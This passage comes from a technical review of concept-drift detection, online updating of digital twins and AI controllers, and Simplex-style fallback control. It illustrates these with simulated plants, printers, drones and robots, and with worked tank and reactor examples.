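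Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020) turned this into a general drift detector in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*. Their procedure first checks that the training data are stable, then fits the model to one part of them. It calculates a score for every parameter on the rest, smooths each score with an EWMA, and combines the smoothed scores into a single number that accounts for their normal spread and correlation. The alarm limit is a high percentile of that number. The procedure then repeats the calculation for each new observation without refitting the model.

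The theoretical advantage of monitoring the score is that, under fairly general assumptions, a small change in P(y|x) always moves the average score away from zero. The same change does not always raise the error rate, because a model can get worse in some conditions and better in others. When the error rate does not rise, an error chart misses the change, even though an updated model would predict better.

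Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 196,587 credit card customers from the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They trained a model to predict defaults on data from 2003 to 2005, used 2006 to set the alarm limit, and then monitored 2007 and 2008. The score chart signalled consistently from about March 2007, and a chart of the classification error from about January 2008. The ten-month lead comes from a single historical event. The drift may also have begun in the 2006 data, since one of the parameters was already rising then.

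The method can also indicate which parameter has changed. Related parameters tend to move together, so Zhang and colleagues apply a correction that separates them. In the credit data, the corrected charts showed a steady rise in the likelihood of default among customers with the same characteristics. In a physics-based twin, the same technique might identify a change in a jacket's cooling effect, but individual parameters in a large neural network have no such meaning.

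Changes in the inputs can still cause false alarms. If the valve starts making larger movements, the scores spread out, and the combined number can exceed its limit even though the average score is still zero. Charts of the individual scores are less prone to this.

### Gradient monitoring in a running twin

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* applies the idea to neural networks inside a model predictive controller. To save time and data, the detector monitors only one added output layer with 3,600 parameters, while the network itself has about 187,000. It uses only the one-step-ahead prediction error, because checking a longer forecast requires waiting for the outcome.

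In a simulated linear plant with two abrupt changes, the detector raised an alarm after 7 and 13 steps. Gradual drift took much longer to detect. In a simulation of metal 3D printing, the steel's properties changed over 200 steps. The alarm came 239 steps after the change began, or about 300 in a second run that also limited the depth of the molten metal. The controller acts every 35.5 milliseconds, so these delays are about 8 to 11 seconds, but in both runs the properties had stopped changing before the alarm.

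The simulated printer also produced an alarm when no new drift had occurred. The researchers had updated the twin with only 300 steps of data from one small region of the print, and its predictions became less accurate as the nozzle moved higher. The alarm was useful because the twin did need another update, but it was not evidence that the steel had changed.

After the first alarm, the detector's reliability depended on how the researchers updated the twin. They ran the linear example 30 times with each method. When they retrained the whole network, the detector missed the second change in 9 runs. When they retrained only the last layer, it gave false alarms after the second change in 23 runs. When they trained a small set of added weights, it had no misses and gave false alarms in 3 runs.

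Resetting the detector also takes time. In the example run of 3,000 steps, monitoring stopped at each alarm and resumed only after the researchers' software had updated the twin and collected 700 steps of new reference data. The detector was off for about 1,700 steps, more than half the run. The researchers assume that drastic changes do not happen in quick succession. If they do, the plant could drift again while the detector is off.

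### Why benchmarks disagree

The best detector varies between benchmarks. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026) found that ADWIN and CUSUM were among the fastest, and that ADWIN caught true changes most often but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley (a relative of CUSUM) and DDM (which flags a rise in a classifier's error rate) were slower but gave fewer false alarms.

*What Changed* (2026) found almost the opposite for some of the same detectors. The researchers first tried to tune each detector to give no false alarms on data without drift. DDM gave false alarms at every setting they tried. Page–Hinkley avoided them only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in SEA, a widely used artificial data stream. ADWIN missed 60% of those changes. Another detector, which in effect places repeated bets against the assumption that nothing has changed, kept its false alarm rate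 at zero, but its delay was 20% longer.

The two benchmarks used different data and settings, so neither ranking is likely to hold for a particular plant. *What Changed* compares delays more fairly by matching the false alarm rates, since any detector can be fast if it raises alarms constantly.

The scoring can also mislead. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that its average delay leaves out the drifts a detector missed. By that measure, a detector that catches one of ten drifts after 5 samples scores better than one that catches all ten after 20.

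Default settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) monitored batches of tabular data over 30 days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected drift on up to 90% of the days with drift, with few false alarms. Maximum mean discrepancy detected almost no drift at its default settings. The researchers changed one variable at a time, which suits the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

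Results from industrial equipment are scarcer. In *PMDT*, Goldfarb, Huang and colleagues (2025) used simulations and data from existing plants to develop twins that detect faults in components of a planned nuclear reactor. Their stricter targets for the basic twins were to catch at least 88% of faults with a false positive rate of at most 2%. The twins easily met the first target but had more trouble with the second in realistic conditions, which the researchers say matches experience in other industries.

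Even a 2% false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, a twin that just meets both targets would give about 20 false alarms for every real one. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore added methods that check whether the twin is competent to make each prediction and refer doubtful cases to an expert. For these versions, they aimed to catch 99% of faults with a false positive rate of 0.5%, which would still mean about five false alarms for every real one.

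### One alarm, several possible causes

An alarm shows that the data and the model disagree, but the right response depends on why. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) lists three possible causes of a suspect reading: the process may have changed, the instrument may be failing, or the software that carries the reading may have lost, repeated or altered it. The paper argues that existing methods mostly deal with one of these causes, or detect a problem without identifying it. Tampering is another possible cause. Spirito and Lamb's *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (2023) demonstrated attacks on the data of digital twins for a simulated nuclear plant.

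For the tank with the cooling jacket, the evidence and the response might look like this:

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model out of date after a deliberate change, such as a new valve | Sensors agree with one another, and the change matches the maintenance log | Update the twin |
| Failing equipment, such as a fouling jacket | Sensors agree, but the jacket removes less heat each week | Clean or repair the equipment |
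| Biased thermometer | A second thermometer disagrees | Recalibrate or replace the thermometer |
| Fault in the data path | The display on the instrument differs from the stored value, or values repeat exactly | Repair the connection and discard the affected data |
| Attack | Stored values differ from the instrument, and access records show an intruder | Isolate the system and stop using its data |

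Updating the twin is the wrong response in most of these cases, and it can hide the fault. If the twin is updated to match the weaker cooling effect of a fouled jacket, its predictions become accurate again and the alarm stops, while the deposits keep growing. Engineers can guard against this by also setting a limit on the estimated parameter. For example, they could order a cleaning when the estimated cooling effect falls below 0.035, however small the residuals are.

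Automatic detectors often do not make these distinctions. In *What Changed*, every detector that monitored prediction errors raised an alarm when only the inputs had changed. Such an alarm implies that the model needs retraining, but the relationship between inputs and results had not changed.

*Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek et al., 2026) addresses a similar confusion in factories. When a production line starts making a new product, its data change just as they might in a breakdown. A modified Page–Hinkley detector finds the change, and a model trained on labelled examples then classifies it as a failure or not. The model needs examples of failures, which a well-run plant may lack. A simpler aid is to give the detector the production schedule, so that it can account for the change when a new product starts.

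### Checks that do not rely on the twin

A second sensor exposes slow sensor drift that one-step residuals hide, because the difference between the two readings contains the whole accumulated bias. If a tank has two thermometers with independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.28 °C. If one thermometer drifts by 0.01 °C a minute, the average difference passes three times that standard deviation after about 85 minutes. Averaging ten readings at a time reduces the noise and shortens the delay to about half an hour.

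When two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, but their readings don't show which. Adding a third can identify the faulty one if the other two are accurate. But sensors of the same type in the same liquid may age in the same way, and a technician who calibrates all three against a faulty reference gives them all the same bias.

Goldfarb and colleagues developed a tool that uses simulations to choose the best combination of sensors and their positions, based on cost, reliability and the faults each sensor would help to detect. They also tested algorithms that detect calibration drift and correct the readings automatically, with an accuracy above 80% in initial results. At that accuracy, engineers would have good reason to check a correction before a controller uses it, because a wrong correction adds its own bias.

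Physical balances provide another check. Cooling water removes heat at a rate equal to its flow rate times its specific heat times its temperature rise. If 2 kg of water a second warms by 5 °C, it removes about 42 kW. If the twin expects 52 kW at that valve opening, the jacket is cooling about 20% less than it should, and this conclusion does not depend on the thermometer in the tank. If the water had removed the expected 52 kW, an engineer would instead suspect that thermometer or the rate of the reaction.

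Instrument error limits what a balance can detect. If each of the two water thermometers can be wrong by 0.1 °C, the temperature rise of 5 °C is uncertain by about 3%. The measurement is precise enough to confirm a 20% loss of cooling but not a 2% loss. Mass balances have the same limitation. If the flow meters show equal amounts entering and leaving a tank while its gauge shows the level slowly rising, either the gauge or one of the meters is wrong.

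Both checks are passive, so they cannot measure the valve's effect while the tank's level stays on target. Engineers can measure it with a small test signal. Suppose the controller pauses its corrections and alternately adds and removes one unit of inflow. The residuals have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The twin predicts that the level will move by 1 cm each time, but with the new valve it moves by 1.5 cm. If engineers average the product of the residual and the test signal, this 0.5 cm error reaches three standard deviations of the average after about 36 steps.

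A weaker test signal takes longer to reveal drift. Halving the signal to half a unit raises the number of steps to about 144, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal's size. Engineers therefore have to choose between a short, noticeable disturbance and a long, slight one, and neither may be acceptable in a process close to its safety limits.

Test signals expose a stuck sensor, whose reading does not move, and a valve with the wrong effect, but not a constant sensor offset. A gauge that always reads 3 cm too high rises and falls with the test exactly as an accurate one would, so finding that error still takes a second gauge or a manual measurement.

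## Updating the twin while it runs

After a drift alarm, engineers can stop the plant and rebuild its model, or repair the model while the plant keeps running. Stopping interrupts production, and an idle plant supplies no data about how it now behaves. Repairing the model while the plant runs avoids both problems, but it means that a model trained on a few minutes of data controls real equipment. Chen and colleagues found that most existing methods either stop the machine for retraining and offline tests, or install the retrained model untested on the assumption that it has improved.

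### How much of the model to change

The smallest update changes one or two numbers in the twin. If a new valve has altered b, the valve's effect on the tank level, a method such as recursive least squares can correct the twin's estimate. After each step it shifts the estimate in proportion to the residual, and it gives old data less and less weight. Suppose the controller makes adjustments of one unit and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. An estimate of b from ten steps is then typically wrong by about 0.3, and one from 100 steps by about 0.1. Every updating method involves this trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Dynamic output-feedback stabilization of uncertain linear dynamics via digital twins* (2026) studies updating and control together, both mathematically and in simulation. Bayesian inference revises the twin's parameters while a controller based on the latest estimates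 stabilises the plant.

If the equations leave out some of the physics, no choice of parameters will make them fit the measurements. Engineers can then keep the equations and train a small network to predict the remaining error. If the whole model is a neural network, they have to change its weights, and they may have only a hundred new measurements for hundreds of thousands of weights.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that became popular for adjusting large language models, reduces the number of weights to learn. A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction:

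new weights = W + B × A

A and B are tables of numbers whose short side has length r, the rank. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has 16,384 weights, but its correction has only 256 when r = 1. A then combines the inputs into a single number, and B scales that number separately for each output. B starts at zero, so the adjusted network is identical to the original until training changes B. The method suits drift that alters the plant's behaviour without changing its overall structure, because most of what the network has learned still applies.

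### Training a copy while the original stays in charge

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* combines LoRA with a test before installation. The framework keeps a live version of the network that serves the controller and an idle copy that is available for training.

When the gradient detector described earlier raises the alarm, the software waits while the plant runs for one prediction horizon (ten steps in the main example), then collects 100 steps of fresh data. It sets aside every tenth sample and trains the idle copy's LoRA weights on the rest for 100 passes. It keeps the version that does best on the samples set aside. There are 2,670 LoRA weights in this example, in a network of about 187,000. The live model keeps making decisions throughout.

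Next the software collects 30 more steps and scores both models on them. The networks predict a median and a range for the next ten steps, and the score penalises ranges that are too wide and readings that fall outside them. For each new sample, the software subtracts the live model's penalty from the copy's. It then builds 10,000 artificial records by randomly drawing blocks of three consecutive differences, and averages each record. In effect, the copy passes if at least 95% of those averages favour it. Drawing blocks instead of single values partly accounts for the similarity between neighbouring samples.

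If the copy passes, it replaces the live model, and the detector begins the 700-step reset described earlier. Otherwise, it gets more training on newer data. After three failures in a row, the system can stop and call a person.

The two repairs in the 3,000-step linear example described earlier went as follows:

| Event | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Plant changes | step 200 | step 1500 |
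| Alarm | step 207 | step 1513 |
| Updated copy takes over | step 356 | step 1663 |
| Detector works again | step 1056 | step 2363 |

Detection was faster than repair, which took about 150 steps each time, including at least 140 spent waiting for data. In total, the stale model was in use for 319 steps, more than a tenth of the run.

### Did the updates help?

The researchers ran each of ten methods 30 times. The network that never updated had the largest prediction errors, and its 90% prediction ranges almost never contained the plant's noise-free response.

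Updating either the last layer or the LoRA weights at every step generally kept the plant closer to its target, and broke fewer limits over the whole run, than waiting for an alarm and testing an updated copy before installing it. The step-by-step methods start correcting the model as soon as the plant changes, whereas the tested method keeps using the outdated model while it gathers data. The tested method scored better on prediction accuracy, but the comparison favours it because the researchers scored it only between the installation of an updated model and the next alarm. They scored the step-by-step methods over the entire period.

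Retraining all 187,000 weights was unreliable. Retraining at every step gave the worst tracking and the most violations of any updating method. Retraining in batches caused the missed alarms described earlier, in 9 of 30 runs when the retrained network was tested before installation and in 12 of 30 when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers hypothesize that the retrained network had fitted its small batch too closely, which made its gradients erratic and a real change harder to distinguish.

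LoRA gave similar results with and without the test. The test mattered more for whole-network retraining, where the version without it had much more variable tracking and sometimes very high violation rates. One would expect this, because a safeguard helps only when an update has gone wrong.

The test may be too easy to pass. It compares the copy with a model that the alarm has already flagged as suspect, so a copy can win and still be poor. Each penalty also covers ten steps ahead, so neighbouring samples share nine of their ten steps. Blocks of three are short for data that overlap so much, so the test probably treats 30 samples as stronger evidence than they are. The researchers considered requiring the copy's prediction ranges to reach their intended accuracy, but point out that this could take far more data or be impossible.

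If the plant changes again before the repair is finished, the researchers argue, the test withholds the copy, which leaves the stale model in use. They understate this drawback when they describe it as only a slower response.

### A simulated metal printer

The researchers also tested the framework on the simulated metal printer described earlier, where the controller sets a laser's power to follow a target temperature. They created drift by gradually replacing 7.3% of the steel with another grade. This time, the framework collected 300 steps for training and 50 for the test.

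Here the tested copy had an average temperature error of 35 K, compared with 43 K for LoRA updates at every step and 57 K for no updates. By a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, updating at every step was the worst of the three. It overshot badly at the start of new layers, before the steel had changed.

In the run that also limited the depth of the molten metal, the depth exceeded its upper limit in 15.5% of steps with the tested copy, 18% with step-by-step updating and 46% with no updates. The controller's design allowed for about 5%, so even the best method exceeded the limit three times as often as intended. Part of the excess came from the delay before updating, since detection took about 300 steps and collecting data took at least 400 more.

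Step-by-step updating did well in the simulation of the linear plant but badly in that of the printer. The printer spends most of its time on straight runs, where the molten metal behaves differently than at corners and layer changes. The researchers think that constant updates fitted the network to the straight run just printed, which made it worse at the next corner. The linear plant had no such contrast, so frequent updating seems to suit a plant whose recent past resembles its near future. The printer results are weaker evidence, though, because they lack the 30 repeated runs used for the linear plant.

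### Twins that updated on real hardware

The framework has yet to control a physical machine, but simpler forms of updating have. Several of the same researchers worked on a robot that shapes steel strips with an English wheel, a pair of rollers that stretches sheet metal into curves. Chen, Suraez and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Digital Twin of Sheet Metal Forming*, trained a model on 75 strips and used it to plan up to six passes through the rollers, with cameras measuring the strip after each pass. The model has the form

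next shape = A × present shape + B × tool path

where a network first translates the shape into a longer list of numbers that makes this linear form work. Steel hardens as it bends, so a given path has less effect on later passes. The model had no input for hardening and overestimated what each path would do.

During forming, recursive least squares updated B but not A, because a few passes could not support a reliable change to the whole model. It updated B if the prediction was off by more than 3 mm or if the strip had moved less than 3 mm since the last pass. The second condition detects a lack of progress even when the predictions look acceptable.

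With updates, the largest error in the final shape fell from 12.64 mm to 2.79 mm for a strongly curved target, and from 7.34 mm to 1.09 mm for a gentler one. The updated model predicted less bending for each path, so the controller chose steeper paths. Both improvements are much larger than the ±1.5 mm variation between repeated runs, although two target shapes are a small sample. The controller used each new B without testing it first. There was no time for a test within six passes, and a bad update would have wasted a strip of steel.

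Small drones have to adapt within seconds. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, began with simple flight equations and added networks that learned the remaining error in acceleration from the last two to five seconds of flight. The software updated the networks every three seconds and retrained the drone's control policy in the corrected simulator every five seconds. This addresses the problem, noted earlier, that a policy trained on an old twin does not change when the twin does. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots, connecting a continuously synchronised twin directly to policy training.

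In simulated hovering against a strong, steady push, the fixed policy ended 1.23 m from its target and the updated one 0.11 m. A rival controller, trained in advance against random pushes, did about as well when the push was within its training range. Beyond that range, it ended 0.23 m away when hovering and crashed when following a path. The researchers then flew real drones, attaching a stand to one, which raised its weight from 190 g to 260 g, and aiming a fan at it. The policy compensated after two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds. The drone relied on a motion-capture system and a powerful desktop computer, which few working drones have.

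Pan and colleagues describe their policy as deliberately overfitting to current conditions. That works for a drone that can relearn within seconds, but would be a poor choice for a plant that must handle a rare emergency correctly the first time. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) also restarts its simulated flights from the drone's most recent real state to limit compounding errors.

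### Learning a fault as normal

As noted earlier, updating a twin to match a fouled jacket silences the alarm, and testing the copy does not prevent this. A copy trained on the fouled jacket predicts better than the live model, so it passes, and the detector then takes its new reference data from the fouled jacket. Suppose each alarm comes after the jacket loses another 5% of its remaining cooling capacity. After ten successful updates, it has lost about 40% of its original capacity, and every alarm has appeared to be resolved. The rule of calling a person after three failed tests does not help, because none of these tests fails.

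*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (2024) calls ordinary retraining "reason agnostic" because it adapts the model without diagnosing why the model got worse, and proposes finding the cause first and choosing the remedy to match. A precaution that takes less work is to compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version from the day the plant was commissioned. LoRA makes this easy because it keeps the original weights.

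Leaving the model unchanged can also hide faults. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) considers a ship's motor that starts to run cooler for a harmless reason. If its normal temperature falls by 10 °C and the model does not change, the residual becomes −10 °C. A fault that heats the motor by 10 °C then brings the residual back to zero, and no alarm sounds. The paper also warns that retraining on a fixed schedule gives unpredictable results when the data come from both before and after a change. Collecting data only after an alarm avoids this mixture if the change is abrupt, but not if it is slow fouling, which continues during collection.

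### Data that cannot identify the plant

A well-controlled plant produces repetitive data, and very different models can fit them equally well. Take the tank with the larger valve, so that b = 1.5, and a controller that always sets u(t) = −0.5 × x(t). The recorded levels follow

x(t+1) = x(t) + 1.5 × u(t) = 0.25 × x(t)

Suppose a learning program fits the more general model x(t+1) = a × x(t) + b × u(t). The true values, a = 1 and b = 1.5, fit perfectly, but so do a = 0.35 and b = 0.2, because 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 and 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.2 both equal 0.25. More data from the same controller cannot distinguish the two pairs, and both would pass a test on such data.

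The difference appears only once the new model is in use. A controller that uses the second model to remove the deviation in one step will set u(t) = −1.75 × x(t). In the real tank, this multiplies the deviation by 1 − 1.5 × 1.75, or about −1.6, so the level swings further at every step and the previously stable plant becomes unstable, even though the update passed its test.

Knowledge of the plant can resolve the ambiguity. A tank with no leak holds its level, so an engineer can fix a at 1, and the same data then give b = 1.5. Chen and colleagues recommend using physics this way to restrict what an update may change, and warn that unrestricted estimates can reach impossible values, such as a negative stiffness. The small test signals described earlier also help, but they disturb the plant.

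Recursive least squares has a related problem when the controller makes almost no adjustments for a long time. The version used for the steel strips discounts older evidence by 10% at each update. If a method like this ran continuously through such a period, it would keep discarding evidence without gaining any. After 50 steps, its sensitivity to the next informative reading could be almost 200 times higher, and one noisy measurement could throw the estimate far off. Updating only when there is a reason to, as the strip-forming robot did, reduces this risk.

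### Forgetting rare conditions

Training on recent data can also make a network worse at handling conditions that have not occurred recently, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The printer's trouble at corners may be a mild case. Forgetting start-ups and emergency shutdowns is more serious, and months of data may not include any.

LoRA limits the damage but does not rule it out. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so engineers can undo an update by removing the correction. While the correction is in place, however, it applies to every input, including inputs from conditions the new data did not cover. A test on the latest 30 steps would not reveal the harm. Engineers could add recordings of past shutdowns to the test, but if the plant has changed, those recordings are partly out of date too.

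For recurring conditions, such as the seasons, *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* suggests storing each tested correction and reusing it when the conditions return. The researchers leave this to future work. This method would need a reliable way to recognise which conditions the plant is in.

### Learning from the results of its own errors

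A controller's model influences which data the next model learns from. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their drones. Errors in the learned correction affect how the drone flies, and the flight supplies the data for the next correction.

Operating data corrects some of the twin's errors but not others. If the twin overestimates the cooling from a nearly open valve, the controller will try that setting, and the measured cooling will correct the twin. If the twin underestimates the cooling, the controller will avoid the setting and never collect the data that would reveal the error. The plant may then run inefficiently for years, even though the twin accurately predicts the results of the settings in use.

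Repeated updating may not settle on a single answer either. If a twin's equations have the wrong form, fitting finds only the best approximation, and *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) notes that the remaining error may depend on the controller's policy. A new model leads to a new policy, which moves the plant to conditions where the model's errors are different. Pan and colleagues plan to have their drones fly some manoeuvres chosen for what they reveal about the model. Such exploration is more practical with a laboratory drone than with a reactor.

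## Switching to a simpler controller or to reduced operation

Replacing an outdated model took about 160 steps in the simulated linear plant described earlier, and a plant has to stay safe in the meantime. A fallback controller that is simpler and better understood than the AI controller can take over, or operators can reduce the plant's operation. Both measures have to start early enough to work.

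### How much time there is

In the tank example, the new valve has 2.5 times the effect that the twin predicts. With k = 1 the controller overshoots, and each deviation is 50% larger than the one before. If the deviation starts at 1 cm and the tank overflows at 20 cm above the target, the deviation is 17.1 cm after seven steps and 25.6 cm after eight, so the tank overflows at the eighth step. A drift detector with an average delay of ten steps would usually raise the alarm after the overflow.

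A fixed limit on the deviation can act sooner because it doesn't have to accumulate evidence. It still needs a margin, since the deviation keeps growing while the fallback takes over. If each step multiplies the deviation by g, and the takeover needs d steps, the highest safe threshold is

threshold = limit / gᵈ⁺¹

The extra step allows for a reading that falls just short of the threshold and so doesn't trigger the fallback. With g = 1.5 and a takeover that takes two steps, the threshold is 5.9 cm. The tank's deviation passes it at the fifth step and reaches 17.1 cm before the fallback acts. A fallback with k = 0.5 then cuts the deviation to a quarter of its previous value at every step.

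| Growth per step | Step at which a 1 cm deviation passes 20 cm | Highest safe threshold with a two-step takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62 | 17.3 cm |
| 20% | 17 | 11.6 cm |
| 50% | 8 | 5.9 cm |
| 100% | 5 | 2.5 cm |

At 5% growth, the same detector leaves about 50 steps for an unhurried response. At 100% growth, the threshold is so low that ordinary disturbances may trigger it. A fixed limit also misses any deviation that settles below it, as when the fouled tank ran half a degree too warm, so a plant needs a drift detector as well.

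### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such a takeover is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the advanced one.

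Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program tries first, and a guard lets it rearrange the items but not alter them. A quick test then checks whether the list is in order. If the test fails or time runs out, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead.

Commands to a plant are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover the plant after the command, which is easier to determine. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.

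The unstable reactor from the theory section shows where such a region comes from. Its temperature deviation grows by 20% a step on its own. Suppose the fallback can remove at most 3 °C a step:

next deviation = 1.2 × present deviation − 3

When the reactor is 14 °C above target, full cooling reduces the deviation to 13.8 °C in one step and keeps reducing it at every step after that. When the reactor is 16 °C above target, the deviation rises to 16.2 °C and keeps rising even with full cooling. Above 15 °C, the fallback cannot reduce the deviation, however well its designers verified it.

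The switch therefore has to happen before 15 °C, and there are two common ways to arrange this. One, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the region by the furthest the plant could move in one time step. If the worst the AI controller can do is leave the cooling off, the limit is 12.5 °C, because 1.2 × 12.5 = 15. The other way is to predict the result of each command. At 13 °C, a command that removes 1 °C leads to 14.6 °C and may go ahead, while a command to do nothing leads to 15.6 °C and triggers the switch. Prediction lets the AI controller work closer to the boundary, but it relies on a model of the cooling, and that model may have drifted.

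The fallback only has to keep the plant safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises, so it can do less than the AI controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. In Sha's own example, the Boeing 777, the fallback is more capable. It is a secondary controller based on control laws from the older 747, and the sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

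Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching logic, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the design allows for. A fallback that runs on the same overloaded computer as the AI controller could fail the first two requirements.

### Tests on a pendulum and a robot

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex system for a real pendulum that has to balance upright on a rotating arm. The advanced controller was a small neural network trained in simulation, and the fallback was a standard controller that responds in proportion to the error. The two ran in isolated parts of one computer, and the network had no direct access to the motor.

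Every two milliseconds, a monitor combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into one index, equal to 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The monitor switched to the fallback controller when the index passed 1 or when the network's output arrived late. In one test, a strong push drove the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control. The fallback controller took over and restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

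This monitor used only the current state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They had little computing time to spare and expected their estimate of the region where the fallback works to be smaller than the true one. To check the estimate, they varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no point on the estimated boundary from which the fallback failed. That is some protection against drift, though a fouled jacket or worn valve can easily change a parameter by more than 5%.

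A test on a wheeled robot shows how much damage model error can do to the switching rule itself. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, required the robot to stay within 1 m of its path. They deliberately introduced control faults; in the basic simulation, for example, they reversed the main controller's steering. The decision module predicted where the robot was heading and switched to a verified path-following controller if the robot was about to leave the recoverable region. The researchers tried several prediction lengths in steps of 0.05 seconds:

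| Prediction length | Worst deviation, simulation that matches the model | Worst deviation, simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Worst deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Looking one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs of the matching simulation, but it was not enough on the real robot with any of the fallback settings. On the real robot, only looking 15 steps ahead kept every run within 1 m. The last two columns come from circular tracks, and the real robot drove the circle used in the simulation as well as tighter ones. The equations behind the recoverable region left out wheel slip and motor delays. Looking further ahead made up for this by triggering the switch earlier.

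Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial, and suggest building the missing physics into the model instead. Until the model includes that physics, the length is another setting that can go out of date, since 15 steps may be enough on new tyres but too few on worn ones.

They then had a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, control the robot, and set the prediction length to 12 steps. In three runs on an urban track, the fallback took over once per run on average, excluding switches at the start and end of the track, for about a second at most. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond control period. Three runs by a network that mostly drove well provide little evidence about rare failures, but the fault tests on the same robot were much harsher.

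### When drift affects the fallback too

Drift can make the AI controller less trustworthy and weaken its fallback at the same time. Suppose fouling reduces the reactor's maximum cooling from 3 °C to 2 °C per step. The boundary of the recoverable region then falls from 15 °C to 10 °C. A rule that switches to the fallback at 12.5 °C now switches too late, because even at maximum cooling the next deviation is 1.2 × 12.5 − 2 = 13 °C.

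Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex was designed for software failures, and that its switching limits may become invalid when the plant itself changes. They keep the fixed limits and add a monitor that estimates the gap between the plant's behaviour and the model, in effect a filtered residual. If the gap grows too large, the fallback takes over even if the plant is still well within those limits. They also design the fallback to tolerate changes in the plant, for instance by using the monitor's estimate to cancel the disturbance.

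In simulations of an aircraft's pitch, a sudden failure roughly tripled the disturbance. The monitor detected it within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 runs with different starting conditions. The monitor missed another failure that made the disturbance oscillate too fast for its filter. The fixed limit would still detect that failure, but later, so the aircraft would take much longer to settle.

The monitor also cannot detect bad commands from the advanced controller, because it takes those commands into account when it predicts the plant's motion, so the fixed limit has to catch them. When Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha made the controller issue random commands, the fixed limit triggered the switch about 0.3 seconds later. Their proof assumes that sensors and actuators work and that engineers know how large the changes in the plant can be. The failures they tested were abrupt, so the 0.2-second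 result does not show how the system would handle months of gradual wear.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that when a fallback can't be verified in advance, checking commands while the system runs can replace that verification. This could help when the fallback is out of date, because the checks can use the current model. But the model still has to be right, and Jäger and colleagues warn that such checks may not finish in time on a small computer. A simpler precaution is to let the fallback run the plant for an hour every month while everything is working, and see whether it controls the plant adequately.

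A biased sensor is harder to handle than a changed plant. If the reactor's thermometer reads 3 °C low, a switch set for a deviation of 12.5 °C happens at a true deviation of 15.5 °C, which is too late even with full cooling. The simple controller then tries to recover using the same false reading. *RSimplex* assumes this case does not occur. The remedy, as described earlier, is a limit with its own sensor.

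Some designs make the problem worse by placing the twin between the sensors and every controller. *Integration of Control Methods and Digital Twins for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (Al Rashdan, Farber and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which the AI supervises simpler control layers, and a person can set the targets in its place. The twin also selects whether those layers receive a real measurement or its own estimate, because sensors are expected to fail often in harsh reactor conditions. If the twin has drifted, removing the AI still leaves the simple controllers working from the twin's estimates, so a fallback for a distrusted twin needs a direct connection to the instruments.

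### Altering only the dangerous commands

Switching completely to a simpler controller loses everything the AI controller does well. A safety filter preserves more of it, because the filter leaves safe commands alone and changes dangerous ones as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, whose value is positive while the plant is safe and reaches zero at the safety limit. The filter restricts how quickly this value can fall.

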